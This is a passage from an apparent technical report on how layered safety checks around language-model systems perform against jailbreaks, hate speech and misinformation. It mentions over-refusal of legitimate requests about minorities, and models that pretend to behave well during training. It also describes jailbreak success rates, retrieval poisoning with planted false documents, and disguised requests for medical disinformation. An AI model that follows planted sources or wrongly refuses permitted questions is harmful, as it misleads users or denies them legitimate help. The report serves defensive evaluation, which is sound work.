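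The study on Vicuna has a different limitation. All its safeguards protected the same model and were tested on the same requests, and the same main grader judged whether an attack had succeeded. Any of these shared elements could produce a correlation between the safeguards' failures. To find out whether the shared model was responsible, researchers would have to change the model and keep the safeguards the same. Llama 2 was only a partial test, because the attack succeeded on it too rarely to give stable correlations.

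Which cases are difficult may depend on the kind of check. On Yang's main data, the actions that were hard for a judge were not noticeably harder than average for the rules. But on another team's shell commands, difficulty accounted for most of the overlap between the rules and the judges, so some cases may be hard for both.

An operator can look for common weaknesses before any measurements exist. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers identify conditions that would defeat several components at once and then change the design, rather than relying on separate development to prevent joint failures. Dung and Mai similarly check seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three of the methods train a model with feedback on its answers from people, another AI system or a weaker supervisor. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all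 three. These include a model only pretending to behave well during training, and good behaviour not carrying over to new situations. These are judgements rather than measurements, but an operator can use them to identify combinations worth testing.

The council could make the same kind of table for its assistant, with a row for each check and a column for each difficulty, such as polite paraphrase, an unfamiliar language, a false claim that takes outside records to detect, or a harm that the policy omits. If every check fails in a column, adding another check of the same kind would not close the gap.

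### How to test a set of checks

A useful test first runs the attacks without any checks, so that no check gets credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway. On Llama 2, for example, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed which attacks succeeded. The run without checks also shows whether the test set is hard enough. If the model refuses nearly everything by itself, the test shows little about the checks.

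The next run uses the full pipeline, with the checks in the same order and settings as the live system. The operator should use at least two kinds of attack, since the guard model around Vicuna looked excellent against one and weak against the other. The attacks should also adapt to the whole pipeline, because prompts written to beat individual checks may fail where a determined attacker could succeed.

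One run of each test is not enough. On Llama 2, the comparison was too unstable to support any conclusion. The correlation between the first two runs without safeguards was 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna. But a third run without safeguards had correlations of 0.24 and 0.17 with the first two. In 4.7 per cent of repeated judgements of the same answer, the automated grader also gave a different verdict on whether the attack had succeeded.

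The operator should also record the exact model version used for every call. In Yang's study, the provider used a different version from the one requested for 50 of one judge's 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the log field that named the model.

Joint misses are rare if the checks are good, so measuring their rate takes many harmful cases. On one of Yang's sets, the rule layer and a judge never missed the same action in 129 cases, but the true joint miss rate could still be more than 2 per cent. With 3,000 cases and a true rate of 1 per cent, the operator could expect about 30 joint misses, give or take 11.

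The council also has to test the assembled pipeline on harmless requests, because adding up the refusals from separate tests can underestimate the total, as it did for the seven safeguards around Vicuna. The test should include ordinary requests from residents and many legitimate questions about crime, religion and minorities, since such questions may be too rare in normal traffic to reveal a problem.

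To measure what each check adds to the rest, the operator switches off one check at a time and leaves the others running. This avoids a problem with staged tests, which add checks one at a time and give the first check most of the credit. Seven checks require eight runs, one with everything on and seven with one check off, instead of the 128 needed to test every combination. Comparing each of the seven runs with the full set shows how many more harmful requests get through without the check and how many more harmless ones receive an answer.

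This method can make two checks that catch the same cases both appear useless, because removing either one changes nothing. An operator who then removed both could lose all the protection they provided. Before removing more than one check, the operator should therefore test the pipeline with all of those checks removed together. A check that stops nothing extra in these tests but causes many false refusals is a good candidate for removal, unless it protects against a kind of attack that the tests did not include.

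## Evidence on hate speech

No published study appears to have compared a prompt check, an output check and both together on hate speech. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's reports on its image and video generators. One report gives separate results for each check but combines all kinds of harm, while others give results for hate without comparing the checks.

### Blocking by stage in image and video generators

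OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images of every kind the company tracks. An automated grader identified the images that broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of them each check would have stopped. In thinking mode, the model produced fewer forbidden images because it reasons before it draws and turns many bad requests into harmless pictures. The last column gives the expected combined rate if the two checks failed independently.

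| Mode | Forbidden images | Image check caught | Prompt check caught | At least one caught | Expected if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 685 | 87.3% | 77.2% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Thinking | 464 | 76.9% | 47.8% | 87.5% | 88.0% |

In standard mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed (69 per cent). In thinking mode, it caught 49 of 107 (46 per cent). Both shares are close to the prompt check's overall catch rates, so the two checks failed almost independently. The failures of the Claude judges in Yang's study overlapped far more, but those judges all assessed the same text, whereas here one check covers text and the other covers images. In a chatbot, the prompt and the answer are both text, so the overlap may be larger. OpenAI did not report how many harmless requests the two checks refused.

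OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for prompts designed to produce hateful images. With the Sunburst model, 87.7 per cent of these prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 11.9 per cent, and 0.36 per cent led to a hateful image that the user would have seen. Images 2.0 had the same final rate, but its safeguards blocked 16.9 per cent, so the newer model left less for them to block. A rate of 0.36 per cent is one in 278, so it may rest on a single image.

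OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports a test of the output stage alone for video. The company ran hostile prompts through a version of the model trained only to be helpful, then scanned the resulting frames, captions and sound. In the combined extremism and hate category, the output check missed 3.2 per cent of the forbidden videos and wrongly blocked 0.9 per cent of the acceptable ones. Adding a prompt check could have stopped at most that 3.2 per cent. This is the best evidence that a single strong output check can stop most hateful material, although OpenAI did not adapt the prompts to the check.

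An output check can also trigger a second attempt. In *RapGuard* (Jiang, Tan and Yue, 2024), older models that accept images reviewed their own answers together with the request. If an answer seemed harmful, the model answered again with a warning tailored to that request. On hate speech prompts that paired a harmful picture with harmful words inside it, the share of harmless answers rose from 51.5 to 98.5 per cent. The results do not show how much of the gain came from the check and how much from the warning.

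### How much hate speech models write on request

HateBench, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues, measured how much hate speech language models produce and how well automatic detectors recognise it. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the study and added three newer models. They prompted each model about 34 groups, including Muslims, refugees, women and people with disabilities. Half the prompts asked for something toxic, harmful or negative, and the other half for something good or neutral. They also ran each prompt inside two jailbreaks from the original study, for a total of 1,836 responses per model.

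| Model | Hateful responses, original study | Hateful responses, re-run |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 (GPT-4 Turbo in the re-run) | 312 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | – | 1,253 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | – | 0 |

Three of the four OpenAI models produced no hate speech. Becker and colleagues attribute the change in the older OpenAI models to the company blocking the two jailbreaks, one of which still worked on GPT-3.5. But both jailbreaks were already known, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a new attack. The re-run also included none of the leading models of late 2026, and GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b are small models from 2025. Mistral's result shows that an operator who builds on an open model can't assume the model will refuse.

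Different model versions cannot explain the increases for Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT, because both studies used the same versions. People labelled the original responses, while GPT-5-mini labelled the new ones. When GPT-5-mini relabelled the original set, it found about 12 per cent more hate speech than people had. That bias is too small to explain increases of 24 to 139 per cent, so something else in the set-up must have differed. The zeros are more convincing, however, because GPT-5-mini tends to label too much as hateful.

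Jailbreaks accounted for 85 per cent of the hateful responses. Only 918 of the prompts given to Mistral asked for something negative, so at least 335 of its responses labelled hateful came from requests for a positive or neutral remark. Jailbreaks may also explain this result. Some of the 335 labels are probably wrong, but a request that mentions no hostility can evidently still lead to a hateful answer.

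### How well detectors recognise it

Detector performance changed little. On the original responses, the nine detectors had F1 scores between 72 and 84. The best, TweetHate, scored 84 in the re-run and 86 in the original study. OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model also scored 84. It reached 89 on the new responses, but an OpenAI model had labelled those, which probably raised its score.

F1 scores depended heavily on who or what had written the text. Omni-moderation scored 94 on responses from GPT-3.5, 66 on those from GPT-4 and 52 on posts written by people. Part of the drop between the two models arises because F1 falls when hateful texts are rarer. Leaving out refusals, hateful texts made up 72 per cent of the GPT-3.5 set and 30 per cent of the GPT-4 set. A detector that caught 90 per cent of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones would score 93 with the first mix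 and 84 with the second. The mix probably does not explain the whole drop, so hate speech from better models may also be harder to detect.

The low scores on human writing matter for a system that retrieves web pages, because people wrote most of the abuse it will find. Even TweetHate scored only 66 on those posts. An operator who tests a detector on model-written answers may therefore overestimate how well it will work on retrieved pages, such as the anonymous post in the council example.

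### Hostility phrased as a reasoned argument

*Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies of harmful language and found that most dealt with open abuse (slurs, stereotypes and profanity), which is easier to label. Much hostile language toward minorities contains none of these. The writer cites a value that nearly everyone shares, adds a claim about the group, and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion.

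In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested detectors on this kind of text, which they call soft hate speech. They used a language model to turn 16,426 hostile social media posts into arguments with the same conclusions. They then ranked the arguments and had people check them, keeping 4,745 for the test. For example, one sentence might say that groups that raise crime harm a community, and the next that a certain group raises crime in the town. The text never states the conclusion that the town should expel the group. In a second version, a coded reference replaces the group's name. A third version reads like a social media post and hides the hostility behind disclaimers and hints.

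The table gives the share of hostile texts that each system flagged.

| System | Original post | Argument | Coded group name | Veiled hostility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6% | 70.4% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4% | 73.5% | 56.8% | 42.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7% | 48.9% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
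| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Average of all 12 systems | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

The last three individual systems are guard models, which are built for this task, but they did worse on average than the general-purpose models. Qwen3Guard was unusual in flagging more texts when the group had a coded name. Detection was worst where hostility concerned politics or social class, because such texts resemble ordinary policy debate.

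The figures somewhat exaggerate how often detectors fail. Su and colleagues kept only arguments that had passed a safety filter, which favours texts that detectors miss. Human annotators also missed the intended hostility in some of the texts. In a sample of 500 cases, a majority recognised it in 85 per cent of the plain arguments but only 64 per cent of the veiled posts. Even if every correct flag fell on a post that people also found hostile, detectors would on average have caught only 33 per cent of those posts, compared with 21 per cent of all veiled posts.

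The main test also contained no harmless texts, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. Before choosing a guard, an operator would also need to measure how often it wrongly flags legitimate arguments about crime, immigration and religion. On a mix of hostile arguments and matched friendly ones, the majority verdict of human annotators was right 86 per cent of the time.

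A further experiment by Su and colleagues suggests why detectors fail. They added the unstated middle step to each text, for instance that the group harms the community. Detection of veiled posts by Qwen3 4B, a general-purpose model, rose from 23.0 to 92.4 per cent. The model could recognise stated hostility but usually did not infer it from the original text. However, the added sentence was openly hostile, so the experiment does not show that a model could supply it reliably. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before giving a verdict, detected only 10.7 per cent of the veiled posts, so such reasoning is not enough.

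### What each checkpoint can add

When abuse is open, a prompt check and an output check often use the same evidence. For example, the purpose of a leaflet full of slurs is clear from both the request and the leaflet itself. The output check then adds little, especially if it uses the same guard model. It adds more when the request and the answer differ, as with Mistral's hateful replies to friendly requests, or when a jailbreak disguises the request.

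Detecting implied hostility takes more context. If a resident asks for "a factual case for putting the town's safety first", the prompt check is unlikely to flag the request. The draft may then combine a remark about safety with the newcomers' supposed share of burglaries. An exchange check can assess why the draft includes that figure, whether the resident asked for it, and what conclusion it suggests. Following the experiment by Su and colleagues, the operator could have one model write down that conclusion and another judge whether the text supports it. Both steps need testing on harmless texts, because an oversensitive model can find a hostile implication in almost anything.

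Intermediate checks can help because a retrieved page may contain open abuse that no other check receives, as in the burglary example. A plan or chain of thought may also contain the missing step, for example by listing "show that the newcomers make the town less safe" as the aim of a paragraph.

The evidence leaves open whether the system should block such a text, because Su and colleagues chose arguments that comply with typical content policies, and some people make similar arguments in good faith. If the claim about the group is false, checking it against reliable records may give a better reason to block the text than a disputed judgment of its tone.

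### Harmless speech that looks hateful

A report on racist abuse has to quote some of it. People who argue against a prejudice often repeat the claim they reject, and members of a group may use a former insult with pride. Dialect can also cause a detector trained mostly on standard English to classify a friendly message as aggressive. All of these kinds of language are more common among the people hate speech checks are meant to protect and their supporters.

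Becker and colleagues tested nine detectors. At the thresholds they chose, eight wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including one by a writer who was glad to be gay. They report 508 false flags and 87 correct ones for Google's Perspective, but these can't all be for texts about gay people, because the original study produced at most 324 responses about any group and the re-run kept only 314 about gay people. The problem disappeared at the original study's thresholds. The results therefore show that a threshold chosen for the best overall score can perform badly for one group, but the exact rate is unknown.

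Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, provide broader measurements. They tested language models on two collections of social media posts, one about social bias and one about implicit hate. These are the errors in the models' first verdicts:

| Model | Social bias: harmless posts flagged | Social bias: hateful posts missed | Implicit hate: harmless posts flagged | Implicit hate: hateful posts missed |
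|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 10% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20% | 11% | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 15% | 64% | 6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 9% | 35% | 29% | 27% |

The harmless posts in these collections are harder to judge than everyday messages, and people disagree about some of the labels. The rates also don't show how many errors involved quotation, counter-speech, reclaimed words or dialect. At these rates, if either GPT-5.1 or Gemini could block a post, they would wrongly block at least 33 per cent of the harmless posts about implicit hate, and 49 per cent if their errors were independent.

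False refusals affect some users more than others. Suppose a check wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless messages that mention a minority and 1 per cent of other harmless messages. A member of the minority who mentions it in half of their harmless messages would have 5.5 per cent of them flagged, while someone outside it who mentions it in one of every fifty would have 1.2 per cent flagged. An average over all users would hide most of this difference, so the operator should report false refusals separately for messages about each group.

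Adding a layer has had a similar drawback in practice. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares an image generator protected by prompt and output checks with the same system when the chat model could also refuse requests, using figures that cover all kinds of harm. On prompts from outside testers, the refusals reduced unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent but raised false refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. On prompts that reflected real use, unsafe results fell only from 7.1 to 6.8 per cent, and false refusals rose from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. Most of the extra false refusals therefore affected requests near the boundary of what is allowed, where much legitimate discussion of hate speech falls.

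OpenAI allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral contexts. An output check must see the user's request to apply such a rule, because the same symbol could appear in a history lesson or in propaganda. For borderline text, revising the answer or asking the user about its purpose would limit the harm of flagging it by mistake.

### When one verdict influences the next

Some systems tell a later check what an earlier one decided. Lu and colleagues studied a related situation, in which a language model judges a post and then reconsiders after a reviewer disagrees. When given invented, misleading feedback against the correct verdict, the models often switched to the wrong one. Most switched more readily from "harmless" to "hateful" than from "hateful" to "harmless", although one showed the opposite pattern. A neutral request to look again did not restore the correct verdict. Asking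 for explicit reasoning or warning the model about misleading feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

The same thing could happen between checks without an attacker. If the prompt check wrongly labels a resident's question as hateful and passes the label on, the output check may agree and block an answer it would otherwise have allowed. Lu and colleagues tested feedback that appeared to come from people, so an operator would need to measure how strongly a model responds to another check's verdict.

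Sharing information can still be useful. The running note of suspicions that Singh and colleagues tested greatly reduced successful attacks. Passing on the evidence without the verdict is safer. The check on retrieved pages could send the output check the fact that the burglary figure comes from an anonymous post with no source, but not its own verdict that the post is hateful. The output check would record its own verdict before fixed rules combined the two.

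When a human reviewer disagrees with the model, the system should also keep the model's first verdict and the reviewer's reason. If the model then reverses itself in an important case, a second person should decide. Otherwise a mistaken or malicious reviewer could get a harmless report blocked or an abusive one released, and the log would show the model and the reviewer in agreement.

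## Evidence on misinformation

A language model system can produce misinformation in two ways. A user may ask for false or misleading material, such as an article claiming that vaccines cause autism. Or a user may ask an honest question and get a false answer, because the model makes a mistake or relies on a bad source. A prompt check can often recognise the first kind, because the request shows what the user wants, but it can do very little about the second, where the request is unobjectionable.

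### Requests to write disinformation

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six public chatbots would produce health disinformation when asked in November 2025. The 90 prompts covered six well-known false claims, including that sunscreen causes cancer. A third of the prompts were direct requests, a third gave the chatbot a character to play, and a third presented the task as fiction. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

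| Chatbot (model) | Direct, out of 30 | Character, out of 30 | Fiction, out of 30 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

Gemini refused every direct request but wrote disinformation for 58 of the 60 disguised ones, so its safeguards seem to have responded to the wording of the requests rather than their substance. Checking the output would have provided better evidence, because the finished article makes the same false claim however the user framed the request. Copilot and ChatGPT both ran recent OpenAI models but produced very different results, so the instructions and filters around a model may matter a great deal, although the two model versions also differed. The test cannot show which part of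 any chatbot produced its refusals.

Even with no disinformation in 90 attempts, the true rate could be about 3 per cent, or higher if the chatbots handle other topics differently. All six claims are famous falsehoods, and a check that detects them may miss a new rumour about a small town. Results can also get worse from one version to the next, since Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023.

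Repeated attempts also help attackers. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, two DeepSeek models wrote nearly all the medical disinformation the researchers requested. An older OpenAI model in Copilot did best, but it kept refusing through four rounds of attempts in only 15 of 50 cases.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test on political content with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8 per cent). The test is more useful than most because a model that refused everything would have scored 50 per cent. In simulated conversations that built up an influence operation step by step, Opus 4.7 scored 94 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90 per cent.

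### Honest questions with false answers

A chatbot that refuses to write disinformation can still be inaccurate. Claude wrote none of the health disinformation that Modi and colleagues requested, but a later version did badly on ordinary questions about voting. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's reporting on a study of seven chatbots. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. A third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

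A prompt check should let all these questions through. Searching the web does not guarantee a correct answer either. Anthropic reported in April that its two models searched the web when answering 92 and 95 per cent of questions about the same elections, but a search helps only if it finds a current page about the right place.

Other audits test whether chatbots repeat false claims already circulating. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35 per cent of responses in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero, and the share of responses that debunked the claim rose from 51 to 65 per cent. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, a smaller increase than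 the title suggests. NewsGuard, which sells ratings of news sources, attributes the increase to chatbots searching the web and trusting unreliable pages.

These rates vary widely between audits and between chatbots. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the share of answers that repeated a false claim or gave no answer fell from 40 to 25 per cent in one month. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time in January 2026, but this round used only ten claims. In the August 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims 10 per cent of the time and Perplexity almost half the time, according to The Decoder.

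NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a more recent test, in which NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. In the test, run in July 2026, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

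Half of those questions assumed that the false story was true, such as one asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A prompt check could flag such a false premise only by looking up the facts, which is the same work an output check would do on the answer. Blocking the question would also be wrong, since the person asking it is the one who most needs a correction.

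### Checking an answer claim by claim

An output check for misinformation has four steps. It splits the answer into separate claims, finds evidence about each, tests whether the evidence supports the claim, and then keeps, corrects, qualifies or withholds the claim. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an automated version of the first three steps to score answers, labelling each claim as supported, unsupported or impossible to decide from the evidence.

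Suppose the council assistant's draft says: "According to local sources, members of the group, most of whom arrived last year to work at the food plant, account for 40 per cent of burglaries." This sentence makes at least three claims. With some invented records, the check might go like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most members arrived last year | The council's register of residents agrees | Supported | Keep it and cite the register |
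| They came to work at the food plant | The plant announced new jobs but did not say who took them | Undecided | Say that some may have come for these jobs, or leave it out |
| They account for 40 per cent of burglaries | Police recorded 50 burglaries and identified the culprits in 40, including two cases involving members of the group | Contradicted | Replace it with the police figures |

When the check splits the sentence into claims, it has to remove the attribution from the last one and test the figure itself. Otherwise, the claim becomes "local sources say that the group accounts for 40 per cent", which the anonymous post fully supports.

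The third step can require arithmetic as well as reading. Even if group members had committed all ten unsolved burglaries, they would account for only 12 of the 50, or 24 per cent, so the police figures rule out 40 per cent, although they don't give the exact share. If the police had solved only ten burglaries, including one by a group member, the share could be anything from 2 to 82 per cent. The check could then neither confirm nor refute the 40 per cent figure, which should be left out of the report and replaced with a note that no reliable figure exists.

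Any qualification has to appear next to the claim it qualifies. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a French magazine that had never published it. The chatbot mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a user who stopped reading earlier would have been misinformed.

Checking claims is slow because each one may need its own search. It can also damage good answers. If the check wrongly flags 2 per cent of true claims, it will flag one, on average, in a report with 50 true claims. An operator can reduce both problems by checking only claims that matter to the conclusion, such as figures, dates and accusations.

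### Faithful to the source but false

Many systems check only whether an answer agrees with its sources, which catches claims the model has added or distorted. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. But this kind of check doesn't establish whether a claim is true, because the source may be wrong and an unsupported claim may still be correct. The sentence about burglaries accurately repeats the post the assistant retrieved, so it would pass a check against that post.

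Source screening can remove the anonymous post before the model reads it, but it can't stop the model from inventing a figure or misreading a good source. An answer check can catch those errors. It can also catch the post's false figure, but only if it has evidence from another source.

Screening is difficult when it relies on a model's general impression of a page. In separate tests of Huang and colleagues' research assistant, the best of five models, GPT-5, detected a planted bad source only 35 per cent of the time. The search system can help before this screening begins. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers picked up a set of partisan sites that Google's products did not promote.

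Eletter and colleagues built a defence, MIRAGE, that compares the retrieved pages with one another instead of judging each page alone. It treats each sentence as a claim and uses a small model to estimate whether claims from different pages support or contradict each other. It also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims. Each claim gets the score

log(1 + *n*) + *α* × trust in the website + *β* × relevance to the question,

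where *n* is the number of claims that support it, and *α* and *β* are fixed weights. MIRAGE then looks for a set of claims with high scores and few contradictions, and gives only those to the main model. If too many contradictions remain, or the claims come from too few websites, it discards all the retrieved material and the model answers from what it learned in training.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini insert errors into retrieved passages while keeping the topic and most of the wording. GPT-4o-mini also answered four sets of questions, and the table shows the average factual accuracy of its answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

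| Altered passages | Model uses all passages | Model uses MIRAGE | Model uses no passages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Half | 53.9 | 83.4 | 75.9 |
| All | 39.9 | 78.0 | 75.9 |

When all the passages contained errors, nearly all the benefit came from ignoring the passages. When half contained errors, MIRAGE scored 7.5 points higher than the model did without retrieval, so it must have made some use of the good passages. With clean passages, it did about as well as ordinary retrieval.

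The result depends on false claims disagreeing with one another. GPT-4o-mini altered each passage separately, so its errors probably rarely matched, whereas people who spread propaganda can publish the same false claim on many sites. If someone copied the burglary figure to three more websites, *n* would rise from 0 to 3 and the first part of its score from 0 to 1.39. The copies would also help the figure meet the requirement for several websites. Discarding the pages works for biographies and other subjects covered in the model's training, but that training is unlikely to include last year's burglaries in one town.

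### Carolina Guide

*Carolina Guide*, the assistant for questions about university policy, combines checks before, during and after generation. Before retrieval, one component refuses requests the assistant must not handle, such as requests for course recommendations and questions about personal data. If the library contains something related, the component suggests a question the assistant can answer.

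The system retrieves only documents that university staff have published in it, so people have screened the sources in advance. While the model writes, its instructions and a fixed output format limit what it can produce. Software fills in each citation from the database, which prevents the model from inventing a source. A final component corrects or rejects drafts that break the rules. If an answer lacks adequate support, the system refuses to give it or refers the user to a human adviser.

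The developers tested the safeguards on 30 questions. The assistant refused 12 of the 14 it should have refused and answered 14 of the 15 harmless ones. They left out the remaining question because the system had found no material on it. In a separate test, they varied the minimum number of citations and had two people review 20 answers at each setting. Two answers contained unsupported claims when the system required no citations, and none did when it required one. Requiring one citation raised the refusal rate from 5.0 to 6.7 per cent, and requiring three raised it to 10 per cent.

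These numbers are too small to show that the citation rule works. The difference between two and zero is not statistically significant, and zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per cent. The developers also adjusted the system while they were writing the test questions. They ran the experiments with GPT-4o-mini, although the design specifies GPT-4 Turbo for writing the answers. They never switched off the first or last check separately, so the results don't show what each one adds.

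The main accuracy test measured retrieval. The first passage the system found was relevant for 89 of 90 questions, but a relevant passage can still lead to a wrong answer. In the test of the safeguards, for example, the system answered a question about the university's Aiken campus by retrieving a genuine, official policy that applied to the Columbia campus, and the final check did not detect the error.

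### Changing, disputed and selective facts

Claim checking is less reliable for facts that change quickly, because the evidence may be out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that US registration deadlines and polling places differ by state, county or precinct and change with every election. A two-year-old official page can therefore support a false answer. The system can reduce this problem by storing the place and period that each document covers and comparing them with those in the question. *Carolina Guide* records the term in which each policy takes effect. For facts that change often, it may be safer to send the user to whoever maintains them. When users ask about voting, Claude shows them a link to a nonpartisan service with current information.

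Other claims are disputed, or the evidence on them is inconclusive. *Polistemics* (2026) tested three leading models on the positions of parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and found specific failures when the evidence was inconclusive. A checker that has to label every claim true or false would make these failures worse, so it should be able to leave a claim undecided. The answer can then report who holds which view and why. However, a system that calls too many claims disputed will give baseless claims the same standing as well-supported ones.

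An answer that misleads without saying anything false is harder to catch. The assistant could describe the two burglaries by members of the group in detail and leave out the other 38 that the police solved. Every sentence would pass a claim-by-claim check, but a reader would conclude that the group is responsible for much of the town's crime. As with veiled hostility, the checker has to work out what a reader would conclude, but here it also has to test that conclusion against the complete record.

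Sources can be selective in the same way. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes an NPR test in which about half of ChatGPT's answers on competitive races cited a network of such sites. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports a NewsGuard audit of seven chatbots, in which 48.2 per cent of 168 answers cited partisan sites that resembled local news. Only one answer identified a site as partisan. The stories on these sites need not be false, so a truth check may not flag them. A source check could at least add a note saying who runs a site, or that its operator is unknown.

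### Checkers that share the model or its sources

A checker may also accept a false claim for the same reason the main model did. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this with AI research assistants. For 100 research tasks, they wrote credible-looking documents that supported a false conclusion and planted them among the pages the assistants could retrieve. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion when no document was planted, but an average of 54.7 per cent did when there was a single one.

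Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with web search had all labelled misleading, and three of those models also powered the research assistants. A model can therefore identify a false document when that is its only task and still rely on it during a long piece of research, which is a good argument for a separate check. Because of this selection, the test leaves out falsehoods that the models can't recognise, and a separate check would do worse against those.

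The position of planted documents in the search results had little effect on adoption, which was 66.2 per cent when they came first and 64.5 per cent when they came last. Moving a doubtful page down the list is therefore a poor substitute for removing it. Timing had a larger effect. A document that arrived before the research began led to adoption in 40.5 per cent of reports, and the rate was much higher for one that arrived just before the assistant wrote its report. A system that screens only its first batch of pages would miss documents that arrive at this later stage, when adoption is most likely.

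The researchers tried two defences. They instructed the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified until primary or independent sources confirmed it, and they added a second agent to check the finished report claim by claim. Each defence reduced the number of false conclusions, but some remained even with both in place. The second agent used the same model as the first and searched the same pages, including the planted ones, so it could find the false document again and take it as confirmation.

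An operator can avoid some of this overlap by giving the checker different evidence, such as police records instead of another web search. Asking for two sources helps only if they are independent. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes an instruction to find at least two independent original records before answering and to trust those records over any summary. Four websites that copied the same anonymous post would not meet that standard. But for many local questions, there are no such records. NPR cites unpublished work by the researcher Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

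Nobody seems to have measured how much better source screening and answer checking work against misinformation together than alone. Zhu and colleagues came closest by testing their two defences alone and together, but the first was an instruction to the research model, not a separate check on sources. In their staged test, Huang and colleagues did not run the output check alone, and they combined misinformation with other kinds of harm.

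The council could run the missing experiment on its own assistant. It would plant a false page in some tasks, insert an invented figure into the draft in others, and leave the rest unaltered. It would run every task with source screening alone, the answer check alone, both, and neither, then count the false claims that reach the final report and the true ones that the checks remove. Source screening should have no effect on the invented figures, so its value depends on how many false claims from the planted pages it stops that the answer check, with access to police records, would have missed.
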